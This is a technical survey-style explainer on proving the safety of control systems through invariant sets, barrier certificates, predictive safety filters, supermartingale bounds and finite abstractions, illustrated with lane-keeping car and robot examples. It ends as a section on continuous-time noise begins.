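In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough, because the state can jump over it in one step. For example, the rule x(t+1) = 1.5 (1 − x(t)²) moves both edges of the lane, x = ±1, to the centre, but it moves the centre to 1.5, which is outside the lane.

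Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method that a computer can carry out. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that satisfies these conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever the disturbance within its allowed range.

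Since B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't require simulating a trajectory or choosing a time horizon. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a weaker version, in which the ban on increase applies only where B = 0. Their statement omits the condition on the slope of B and is false without it. If x rises at a constant speed from 0 and the unsafe states are x ≥ 1, then B = x³ meets every stated requirement, but x still reaches 1.

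The stronger version also makes it easier to search for a certificate, because any weighted average of two certificates is again a certificate, so standard convex optimisation applies. For systems described by polynomials, Prajna and Jadbabaie write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A solver looks for coefficients that make certain expressions sums of squares, which can never be negative. For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. They acknowledge that for general systems even checking a proposed certificate is hard.

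Safety does not require that B never increase. If B measures distance from the centre of the lane, a car that drifts from 0.2 to 0.3 breaks this condition while still far from the edge. Ames and colleagues use *control barrier functions*, which let the margin h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In continuous time, the rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This requirement is only slightly stricter than necessary, because if S is closed and bounded, the slope condition holds, and some controller can keep the system in S, then h satisfies the requirement for some α.

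A 2017 paper on navigation for two-legged robots, which *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites, used barrier functions for systems that move in discrete steps. Write x⁺ for the next state. The condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

where α is now a number above 0 and at most 1. Applying it t times gives h(x(t)) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x(0)). If the system starts in the set, the right-hand side is never negative, so the system never leaves. The number α is the largest fraction of its remaining margin that the system may lose in one step, and α = 1 gives ordinary invariance.

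For the car, let h = 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer edge. With |w| ≤ 0.1,

h(x⁺) ≥ 1 − 0.9|x| − 0.1 = 0.9 h(x),

so the condition holds with α = 0.1. In the worst case, a car that starts in the centre has about a tenth of its margin left after 22 steps, and the margin keeps shrinking without ever becoming negative.

The condition is also useful outside the set, where h is negative and (1 − α)h is closer to zero. If an unexpected gust throws the car to 1.5, the next step brings it back to 1.45 or less. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of its set. However, the condition guarantees only that the overshoot shrinks by at least a tenth at each step, and under a steady gust of 0.1, the car keeps getting closer to the lane but never re-enters it. Even a quick return is of little use if the car crashes when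 it first leaves the lane.

A control barrier function can also make a learned controller safe without any analysis of the network inside it. At each step, a filter takes the network's output and applies the closest input that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose steering by u moves the car to x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and α = 0.5. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5, and it must still be at least 0.25 after the worst gust, so x + u can be at most 0.65 and u at most 0.15. The filter therefore reduces an output of 0.3 to 0.15 and leaves an output of 0.1 unchanged. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on an F-16 jet.

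Limited actuators make h harder to find. For a moving car, h can't simply be the distance to a wall, because the brakes cannot stop the car at once. Ames and colleagues suggest choosing a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defining h as the smallest distance to the wall that the car would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. This value cannot fall while the car brakes, because the smallest distance still to come is never less than the smallest distance over the whole manoeuvre. In general, the calculation covers an infinite future, but for a braking car it ends when the car stops.

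### Stability is a different property

Engineers have traditionally paid more attention to stability than to safety, and a proof of stability is easy to mistake for a proof of safety. A resting point is *Lyapunov stable* if trajectories stay within any chosen distance of it, provided they start close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if nearby trajectories also converge to it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory. Ames and colleagues classify convergence as a liveness property rather than a safety property.

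A stable system can still be unsafe. If x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), every trajectory converges to zero, and x² is a Lyapunov function. But if the safe set is −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, a system that starts at 1 leaves it on the first step, when it moves to −0.9. The system x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) has an unstable fixed point at zero, yet it stays in the safe set 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 for ever if it starts there, because whenever x(t) is between 0 and 1, so is x(t+1). For example, a start at 0.01 leads to about 0.04, 0.15, 0.52 and 0.999, and then to 0.004.

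A Lyapunov function can still help prove safety, because the states where it is at or below a given level form an invariant set. In the first example, x² ≤ 0.25 is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which lies inside the safe set. The largest invariant set inside the safe set is slightly bigger, from −0.5 to about 0.556. Ames and colleagues object to relying on Lyapunov functions for safety because the Lyapunov conditions force every smaller level set to be invariant too, which safety does not require.

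### How repeated finite plans can cover all time

*Model predictive control* replans at every step instead of computing a large invariant set in advance. The controller uses a model to find a plan of N inputs that keeps the next N states safe, applies only the first input, observes the new state and plans again. Because each plan covers only N steps, a safe plan now does not ensure that one will exist at the next step.

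For example, suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per step. Before each step, it can change its speed by at most 1. It could still stop in time by moving 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres. But suppose its controller plans only two steps ahead and picks the plan that covers the most ground without hitting the wall. It chooses speeds 5 and 5, which would bring it exactly to the wall. After the first of these steps, the robot is 5 metres away at speed 5. Even the hardest braking moves it 4 metres and then 3, so it no longer has a safe plan and will crash.

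The survey *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne et al., 2000) solves this by requiring each plan to end in a *terminal set*, a subset of the safe set that some known, usually simple, controller makes invariant. For the robot, the terminal set can contain every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance, which is v(v − 1)/2 at speed v. Braking from any of these states leads to another state in the set. The plan with speeds 5 and 5 ends at the wall with a braking distance of 10 metres, so the predictive controller must reject it. The acceptable plan that takes the robot farthest has speeds 4 and 3, and it ends 3 metres from the wall with a braking distance of 3 metres.

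The proof that a plan will always exist uses the old plan, shifted by one step. Suppose the inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) take the model through safe states x₁, x₂, …, x_N, and x_N is in the terminal set. The controller applies u₀, which moves the system to x₁ if the model is exact and there are no disturbances. The new plan drops u₀ and appends the input that the simple controller would choose at x_N. It passes through x₂ to x_N, which are all safe, and ends in the terminal set because that set is invariant. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. Control theorists call this *recursive feasibility*.

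The controller can replace the shifted plan at any step if it finds a better one, so the system may never enter the terminal set. For example, a car could drive for years while always having a valid plan for stopping. The states from which a valid plan exists form an invariant set, which is often much larger than the terminal set. Planning online saves the designer from describing this larger set explicitly.

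### A filter for a controller that is still learning

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses this scheme to protect a system while a reinforcement-learning algorithm experiments on it. The algorithm proposes an input, and a *predictive safety filter* searches for an N-step plan that begins with an input as close as possible to the proposal, respects all the limits and ends in a terminal safe set. If the proposed input can itself begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

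Their terminal set only has to be one from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits for ever. The state may sometimes leave the set, so the set need not be invariant, but the shifted plan can then lack a valid last step. If the filter cannot find a new N-step plan, it looks for one with N − 1 steps, then N − 2 and so on. The rest of the last full plan shows that each of these shorter plans exists. If that plan runs out before the filter finds a new full-length one, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

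With a learned model, the real system does not land exactly on the planned state. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later parts of the plan. The state planned i steps ahead must respect limits reduced by a fraction εᵢ, where ε₀ = 0 and

εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ρ^(i/2) ε.

Here ε sets the amount of tightening, and ρ, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back to a planned path. One step later, each remaining state in the old plan is one step nearer, so its limits loosen by ρ^(i/2) ε. Feedback reduces the effect of the latest model error on that state by the same factor, ρ^(i/2). If the error is small enough, the loosening offsets it, and the shifted plan still works after a correction. However, the limits tighten further along the plan, which restricts how long a plan can be. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the values in the paper's example, the limits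 are about 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan, and a plan of 58 steps would have no room left.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening there is a size of model error that the filter can tolerate. If the error stays below that size and a plan exists at the start, the system respects its limits at all times with probability at least p, where p is the probability that the error bound holds at every step. They stress that the bound must hold at every step, not just at some. If it failed independently with probability 0.001 at each step, it would eventually fail with probability one.

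A single probability can cover all time here because the unknown parameters in the model are fixed. Suppose the data put the true parameters in a certain region with probability 0.99, and the error bound allows for every parameter in that region. If the region does contain the true parameters, the bound holds at every step, so the chance that it ever fails is at most 0.01, however long the system runs. The argument would not work if the parameters drifted as the system aged.

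Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The algorithm had to learn to swing the pendulum from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) with limited torque, without going below −60 degrees or above 185. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees a second, with the motor off. From the edge of this set, the pendulum can swing out to about 31 degrees, which is outside the set but well within the limits. After eight attempts of 70 steps each, the algorithm had learned the swing without breaking the limits, which it did break when run without the filter. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved. The test shows that the mechanism works on a small problem, but it doesn't establish the theorem's conditions. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by random simulation and estimated the model's error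 from the standard deviation of its predictions, which is not a guaranteed bound.

In the later paper *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail by leaving it without a valid plan. They add a second planning problem that permits violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. Its solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works, much as a control barrier function draws a system back to its safe set.

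### What the proofs assume

The induction requires a model that is valid at every state in the set. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, notes that a model of a real system is only an approximation. A designer can include the approximation error in w, but this leaves less room for disturbances. In the lane example, gusts of up to 0.08 leave only 0.02 for errors in the learned model. A low average error does not show that the model stays within that limit at every state. If the model is wrong by 0.03 in one rarely visited part of the lane near an edge, the proof fails there, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

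The proofs also need a known bound on the disturbance that holds at every future step. If even one gust in a billion is stronger than 0.1, the calculation for the car no longer guarantees that it stays in the lane, and it gives no probability that it will. A designer who cannot rule out such gusts needs a proof that uses their probabilities.

Finally, the controller must have enough force to counter the worst disturbance. Suppose the car that moves to x + u + w faces gusts of up to 0.1, but its steering can shift it by at most 0.05 per step. A steady gust of 0.1 then moves the car outward by at least 0.05 per step, so it leaves the lane within 21 steps of starting in the centre. No invariant set exists inside this lane, and a better model or learned controller would not create one. The designer would need stronger steering.

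## How can the chance of ever failing be bounded when the system is random?

If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the usual goal is to guarantee that the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The usual proof relies on a result about gambling and doesn't require calculating the chance of failure at each step.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Suppose a gambler may place any bet she can afford, but no bet has a positive expected profit. Let M(t) be her fortune after t rounds. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of M(t+1) is at most M(t), which makes M a *supermartingale*. Since she cannot borrow, M is also never negative. If she starts with £1, the probability that she ever holds £100 is at most 1%, however long she plays and whichever bets she chooses.

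This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). If a non-negative supermartingale starts at M(0), the probability that it ever reaches a level λ > 0 is at most M(0)/λ.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the standard proof. Let the gambler stop as soon as her fortune reaches λ, or at round N if it has not reached λ by then. No stopping rule of this kind can give her an expected profit, so her expected fortune when she stops is at most M(0). She holds at least λ in the runs that reached λ, and at least zero in the others. Therefore

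λ × P(M reaches λ by round N) ≤ M(0).

The right-hand side does not depend on N. As N grows, the probability on the left rises towards the probability of ever reaching λ, so the same bound holds for that probability.

This proof depends on the ban on debt. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that without it, the theorem behind the proof would need limits on when the gambler may stop or on how far her fortune can move. A gambler with unlimited credit who bets £1 on every toss of a fair coin also has no expected profit on any toss, but she eventually reaches £100 with probability one.

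Sometimes the bound is exact. If the gambler starts with £1 and stakes her whole fortune on each fair toss, it either doubles or drops to zero, so she reaches £4 with probability 1/4, which equals the bound. Her chance of reaching at least £3 is also 1/4, below the bound of 1/3, because her fortune jumps from £2 to £4.

### Stochastic barrier certificates

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) uses barrier certificates to bound the probability that a random system reaches an unsafe state. For a system that moves in steps, a *stochastic barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

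- B is at most ε at every starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its present value.

If we stop each trajectory at its first violation, B is a non-negative supermartingale along it. A violation takes B to 1 or more, so by Ville's inequality the probability that one ever occurs is at most ε. B(x) is an upper bound on the chance of ever failing from x, and the third condition allows moves to riskier states only if moves to safer ones offset them on average.

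If the starting state is random, ε can be the average of B over the possible starts. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) improves on this by capping B at 1 before averaging. For example, if B is 50 at one start in a thousand and zero at the rest, capping reduces the average from 0.05 to 0.001.

### An example with unbounded noise

Consider a car whose steering error grows with its distance x from the centre of the lane:

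x(t+1) = (0.9 + 0.2z) x(t),

where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution at each step and a violation means |x| ≥ 1. From any position except the exact centre, a large enough z would take the car out of the lane in one step. No interval around the centre is therefore robust invariant.

Another choice is B = x². One step multiplies it by (0.9 + 0.2z)², whose expected value is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. B therefore falls by 15% on average from every position, and it is at least 1 outside the lane. A car that starts at 0.1 has B = 0.01, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the lane.

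The noise fades as the car approaches the centre, so risk does not build up. The expected value of x² at step t is 0.01 × 0.85ᵗ, which also bounds the probability of being outside the lane at that step. Adding these bounds from step 1 onwards shows that the probability of ever being outside the lane in that period is at most 0.057. Ville's inequality gives a tighter bound because it counts each failed run only once.

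Using x⁶ as the certificate gives a much better bound for the same system. The expected factor on x⁶ is about 0.984, so it is a valid certificate, and it shows that a car starting at 0.1 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever leaving the lane. The factor on x⁸ is about 1.27, so x⁸ is not a certificate. The proof with x⁶ tolerates less error in the model than the proof with x². If the noise coefficient is 0.21 rather than 0.2, the factor on x⁶ rises to 1.04 and the proof fails, while x² remains valid up to a coefficient of about 0.43.

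The outcome changes if the noise adds to the state instead of multiplying it. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1z. The expected value of x² after one step is then 0.81x² + 0.01. This is lower than x² when the car is more than about 0.23 from the centre but higher when it is closer, so x² is not a certificate. If it were, B(0) = 0 would mean that a car at the centre can never fail. No other function gives a useful bound for all time either, because with this noise a violation is certain to happen eventually.

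*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that the third condition assumes a form of stability, and that a suitable function may not exist. It instead lets B rise by a constant amount per step, which gives a bound only over a finite horizon.

### Testing a certificate while the system runs

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that Ville's inequality can also help detect when the model behind a certificate is wrong. The monitor watches a single trajectory and keeps a score that works like a gambler's wealth, starting at 1. At each step, it bets part of this wealth that the certificate's value will change by more than the certificate allows on average. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the certificate is valid, the bets have no expected profit, so by Ville's inequality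 the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

In one of their examples, a robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate proves that the robot eventually arrives. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 if the model is right. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 1/2, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and passes 100, the alarm level for δ = 0.01, after about 50 steps.

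The certificate may be invalid even if the monitor raises no alarm, because the monitor tests the condition only at states the system visits. A safety violation could also occur before enough evidence has accumulated to trigger an alarm.

### What a failed search means

If a system stays safe forever with probability at least p, some certificate proves it, but failing to find one does not show that the system is dangerous. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) cite the existence of such a certificate as a standard result for Markov chains on any state space. To see why one exists, let V(x) be the true probability of ever failing from state x. V equals 1 at every unsafe state, and at a safe state it equals the average of V over the possible next states, so V meets the conditions for a certificate. It is also the smallest function that does, because every certificate is an upper bound on it.

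The result does not show how to find V. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives conditions of this kind from a Bellman equation, which relates the probability of failure from one state to the probabilities from the states that may follow. Such an equation is usually infeasible to solve exactly, so engineers look for V within a limited family of functions, such as polynomials up to some degree.

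V may not resemble any function in that family. In the example with multiplicative noise, V is 1 at the edge of the lane. A car just inside the edge moves inward at the next step with probability about 0.69, so V is well below 1 there. This means V jumps at the edge, which no polynomial can do. At x = 0.9, the certificate x² gives a bound of 81% and x⁶ gives 53%, but we can't tell from either number how much of the bound is real risk.

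Researchers know less about *reach-avoid* problems, where the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. According to *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026), earlier work had proved that certificates must exist, but only for individual starting states. The paper extends this result to sets of starting states.

### Certificates for rules about infinite behaviour

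Some requirements concern what happens repeatedly, rather than a first violation. For example, a delivery robot must return to its charger every time it leaves. Computer scientists call a rule about infinite runs *ω-regular* if a machine with finitely many internal states can check it. If we add this machine's state to the system's state, we can write any such rule as a finite list of requirements of the form "visit A only finitely often, or visit B infinitely often". For the robot, A is the set of all states and B is the set of states at the charger.

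Abate and Ichtchenko prove such rules by dividing the state space into regions. The designer chooses a region I in which the system should remain. For each requirement, the designer also chooses a region J, inside I but outside A, from which the chance of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1. From every state in I, the system must also, with probability one, later enter B or J, or leave I. The probability that the rule holds is then at least the probability that the system stays in I for ever. This works because after each visit to J there is at least a fixed positive chance that the system never returns to A, so the probability that it alternates between J and A for ever is zero.

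One example is a casino that lends money. A gambler with $1 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. While she is in debt, she can keep borrowing, but her chance of winning each bet drops to (1 − ε)/2. The fair coin is certain to take her into debt at some point. From a debt of $1, her chance of ever being solvent again is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 82% if ε is 0.1. Each time she falls into debt, she therefore has about an 18% chance of never getting out, so with probability one she eventually stays in debt for ever. Earlier certificates that assign a single number to each state could not prove this, because the expected time until she first falls into debt is infinite.

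A method is *sound* if its certificates prove only true claims, and *complete* if every system that satisfies a rule has a certificate for it. Abate and Ichtchenko's method is both sound and complete for rules that hold with probability one. If a rule holds with a smaller probability p, a certificate exists for every probability below p, but perhaps not for p itself. These results cover Markov chains with countably many states and transition probabilities that do not change over time, such as programs with integer variables.

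These rules do not yet cover a car with a continuous position and speed. Suitable regions still exist for such a system, but nobody has a complete certificate for the requirement that it later enters B or J, or leaves I, with probability one. Completeness also does not provide an algorithm for finding certificates. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, had already given complete rules, but their certificates assign whole probability distributions to states, which makes them hard to construct automatically. Abate and Ichtchenko instead use ordinary numbers, as existing search methods require, but leave the automation to future work.

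### Finite abstractions

An engineer can also approximate the system by a Markov chain with finitely many states instead of searching for a certificate. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that both methods approximate the same calculation. The exact calculation assigns a risk of 0 to safe states and 1 to unsafe states at the final step. It then works backwards, setting the risk at each safe state to the average risk one step later.

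A *finite abstraction* divides the safe set into cells and treats all unsafe states as one extra cell. For each pair of cells, it records the lowest and highest probability of moving from a state in the first to the second. Running the backward calculation with the worst probabilities in these ranges gives an upper bound on the risk, and running it with the best gives a lower bound. The gap between the bounds shows how precisely the risk is known, which a single barrier certificate cannot show.

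The preprint *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) compares the methods on a state that moves by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The state starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The barrier functions in this test may rise by a constant at each step.

| Method | Proven probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
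| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Barrier, small neural network | 0.802 |
| Abstraction, cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Abstraction, cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The true risk of failure is about 1.2%. The best barrier function proves only that the risk is at most 16%, and raising the degree from 12 to 16 did not lower this bound. The finer grid lowers the bound to 2.5%, and Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, for a finite horizon, the grid's bound converges to the true risk as the cells shrink. A grid with cells 0.02 wide needs 100 cells here, but it would need 10²⁰ for ten state variables. Laurenti and Lahijanian consider scaling to many variables a key challenge for barrier functions too.

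Over an infinite horizon, an abstraction works well if the system has a region it cannot leave. For the lane-keeping car with pushes of at most 0.1, the probability of leaving the lane is zero from every cell, so the abstraction proves that the car stays in the lane for ever with probability one. For the car with multiplicative noise, it proves nothing, however fine the grid, because every cell, even the one around the centre, contains positions from which the car could leave the lane in one step. From a central cell that reaches 0.01 either side, this needs a z of about 495, whose probability is too small for an ordinary computer number to represent. But the worst-case calculation applies that probability at every step for ever, so its upper bound on the probability of failure is one. The certificate x⁶ gives a bound of one in a million for a car that starts at 0.1, because it uses the fact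 that the car keeps getting closer to the centre.

Laurenti and Lahijanian remark that, over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe is zero unless the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves. If it does, the probability is the chance of reaching that region safely. The car with multiplicative noise fits neither case, since it never exactly reaches the centre but probably stays safe for ever. Their remark assumes that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, but for this car the probability that the next position is exactly zero is one at the centre and zero everywhere else.

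## What must be assumed about rare, large disturbances?

The lane-keeping car modeled by x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t) stays between −1 and 1 forever if no gust w(t) exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. But an engineer who measures gusts learns more about their typical size than their largest possible size, and often models them as Gaussian. Suppose the gusts are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

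### Three kinds of noise with the same spread

Each step multiplies the variance of the car's position by 0.81 and adds 0.01. The variance therefore settles at 0.01/0.19, which gives a long-run standard deviation of about 0.23 and puts the edge of the lane about 4.4 standard deviations from the centre. If the car could leave the lane and return, its Gaussian position would be outside the lane for about 13 steps in a million.

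A car that starts in the centre takes more than 100,000 steps on average to leave the lane, or about three hours at ten steps a second, but it is certain to leave eventually. Even in the centre, the safest position, the next gust pushes the car out of the lane with probability 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The hazard never falls below this constant, so its sum over time is infinite. The constant is a poor guide to the waiting time, because the car usually leaves after several moderate gusts in the same direction rather than one enormous gust.

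Bounding the noise is not enough to prevent this. Uniform noise with the same variance lies between −0.173 and 0.173. Such gusts can push the car out of any interval that extends less than 1.73 on either side of the centre, and the lane extends only 1. If the car is at the centre or to the right of it, twelve successive gusts of at least 0.14 to the right take it out of the lane. This happens with probability about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the same holds for gusts to the left if the car is on the left. The car therefore has at least this chance of leaving in every block of twelve steps, so it is again certain to leave eventually.

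Now suppose each gust is either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. This noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1, but no gust is large enough to push the car out of the lane.

| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | Largest gust | Steps outside the lane, if the car can return | Chance of staying in the lane for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no limit | 13 in a million | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.173 | about 1 in a million | 0 |
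| Coin toss | 0.1 | none | 1 |

The coin toss is the only noise with this standard deviation that never exceeds 0.1. The engineer therefore could not tell whether the car stays in its lane forever, even from the exact standard deviation. For uniform noise, the chance of staying in the lane forever drops from 1 to 0 at every position in the lane as soon as the bound on the noise exceeds 0.1.

### The best start has either no chance or certainty

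Wu and colleagues prove that this all-or-nothing pattern is general. They make four assumptions:

- The next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance.
- The safe set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary.
- The disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution.
- A compact set D contains every disturbance, and the disturbances land arbitrarily near every point of D with positive probability. This is called *full support* on D.

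Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set. They state the theorem for dynamics that the engineer knows. The equivalence holds even if the engineer doesn't know the dynamics, but the method they build on it requires that knowledge.

One direction is immediate because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe for ever from state x, and suppose that V is positive somewhere. The first two assumptions ensure that V attains a maximum, m. At any state where V = m, V equals the average of V over the possible next states, where unsafe states count as zero. No term in this average exceeds m, so the average can equal m only if the next state also has V = m with probability one. The same argument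 applies at every later step, so a system that starts in one of these states remains among them for ever with probability one. These states are all safe, so m must be 1.

The last step uses full support, as in the argument from the first section. If some disturbance in D could take the system out of the set of highest-value states, the system would leave the set with positive probability. But it leaves with probability zero, so the set is robust invariant.

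Under these assumptions, the best starting state is therefore either certain to stay safe forever or certain to fail. If it is certain to stay safe, other starting states can still have any probability of doing so.

Wu and colleagues credit the first part of this result to Tkachev and Abate, who proved it for a wider class of Markov processes. The earlier theorem uses an *absorbing set* instead of a robust invariant set. The system leaves an absorbing set with probability zero, though some exceptional disturbance might still push it out. The disturbances need not be bounded, so the earlier theorem also covers the car in Gaussian noise. Replacing absorbing sets with robust invariant sets is useful because an engineer can compute the latter from the dynamics and D alone, without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

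Tkachev and Abate also show that if the safe set contains no absorbing set, the probability of remaining safe falls at least exponentially fast. For some number of steps k, the probability of still being safe after k steps is at most some ρ below 1, whatever the starting state. After n blocks of k steps, it is at most ρⁿ. The slow decline produced by a hazard of 0.01/t therefore cannot occur in such a system.

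### What happens without these assumptions

If the distribution of disturbances changes over time, a system can have a good chance of staying safe forever without any robust invariant set. Suppose gusts never exceed 0.1, except that a gust of size 2 occurs at step t with probability 0.01/t². These probabilities are summable, as in the earlier table of hazards, and there is a 98.4% chance that no such gust ever occurs. An engineer who relies on this needs a reason to believe that large disturbances become rarer, which might be that w consists mainly of the errors of a model that keeps improving.

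An unbounded safe set can also let a system move away from danger. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) notes that obstacle avoidance often calls for unbounded safe regions. Suppose a robot moves away from a wall by 0.1 metres per step on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 metres, so its distance x follows x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 + 0.1z, where z is standard normal. No robust invariant set exists, because a large enough disturbance can take the robot into the wall from any distance. However, e^(−20x) has the same expected value from step to step, and it is at least 1 once the robot reaches the wall. By Ville's inequality, a robot that starts half a metre away hits the wall with probability at most e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, however long it runs.

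The set D must also be right, and making it too small is much worse than making it too large. If D is too large, the engineer may fail to find an invariant set, but any set found is genuine. If D is too small, the set found may not be invariant. Suppose an engineer assumes that gusts stay below 0.1, but the true support runs from −0.11 to 0.11 and only one gust in a billion exceeds 0.1. The theorem then implies that the car is certain to leave its lane eventually, though this may take an extremely long time. A car starting in the centre could leave after about 43 gusts of almost 0.1 in one direction and then a single gust of almost 0.11.

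### Certifying the way to an invariant set

Wu and colleagues use the equivalence to design a method for systems whose dynamics and set D are known but whose disturbance distribution is not. They first compute a robust invariant set S inside the safe set, then use sampled disturbances to certify that the system probably reaches S within K steps without a violation. Once the system is in S, it stays safe, so the bound for K steps holds for all time.

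For the second stage they search for a function g of the state that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches S. Let H be an upper limit on g in the part of the safe set outside S. A trajectory that starts with g = β can grow only so many times before it would exceed H, so it must reach S first. The largest number of steps this can take is

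K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, if γ = 1.1 and H is four times β, then K = 15.

If g grows under every disturbance in D, the system is certain to reach S, but this requirement is often too strict to cover any new starting states. Wu and colleagues instead draw M disturbances at random and require growth only under those, though still from every safe state outside S. An established result on optimisation with sampled constraints then shows that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance breaks the growth condition with probability at most ε. The system therefore reaches S safely, and stays safe for ever, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The confidence is over the draw of the M disturbances, which could by chance all be mild.

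The required sample size is

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in g. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 1,461 samples. Their implementation adjusts one extra number, which raises the requirement to 1,528. Greater confidence is cheap, since reducing δ to one in a million takes only 1,988 samples. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes 45,816. Accuracy matters most when the journey to S is long. With K = 15, ε = 0.03 guarantees lasting safety with probability only 63%, and a guarantee of 99% would need about 68,000 samples.

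In their first example, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, when d is 1, the distance grows unless r² is at most 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a smaller disc with 10% of the area. But d has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Even at the edge of the large disc, the point moves outward only if d exceeds 0.36, which is about five standard deviations. An analysis that must allow for every possible d cannot certify any state outside the smaller disc, although failure from most of these states is very unlikely.

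In one run, the new sampling method certified 87% of the disc. Its guarantees ranged from 97% for states that need one step to 63% for those that need 15. A comparable finite-horizon method certified almost the whole disc, but its guarantee for a run of K steps is 0.97^K, which falls below 5% by step 100. For a start at distance 0.45, the new method guarantees 94% for all time.

The experiments covered nine simulated systems with up to six state variables. The robust invariant sets covered between 6.5% and 67% of the safe set, while the regions with a guaranteed safety probability of at least 80% covered between 19% and 98%. For each system, the 80% region was larger than both the invariant set and the region that a worst-case analysis could certify. In 1,000-step simulations of one system from 100,000 starting states, the share of safe runs exceeded the certified bound.

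Only the guarantee about reaching S depends on the samples. Wu and colleagues show this by giving one system four disturbance distributions with the same D. The invariant set stayed the same, while distributions more concentrated around zero generally allowed larger certified regions. The guarantee after the system reaches S depends entirely on D. In all nine systems, D is correct by construction because the simulated disturbances cannot leave it. For a physical system, the engineer would have to justify D in some other way.

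### A published claim of safety with probability one

In a continuous-time model, it might be possible to guarantee safety even with Gaussian noise. The noise in such a model is usually *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose displacement over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. Because the path cannot jump over the boundary of the safe set, a controller could perhaps push the system back just before it reaches the boundary.

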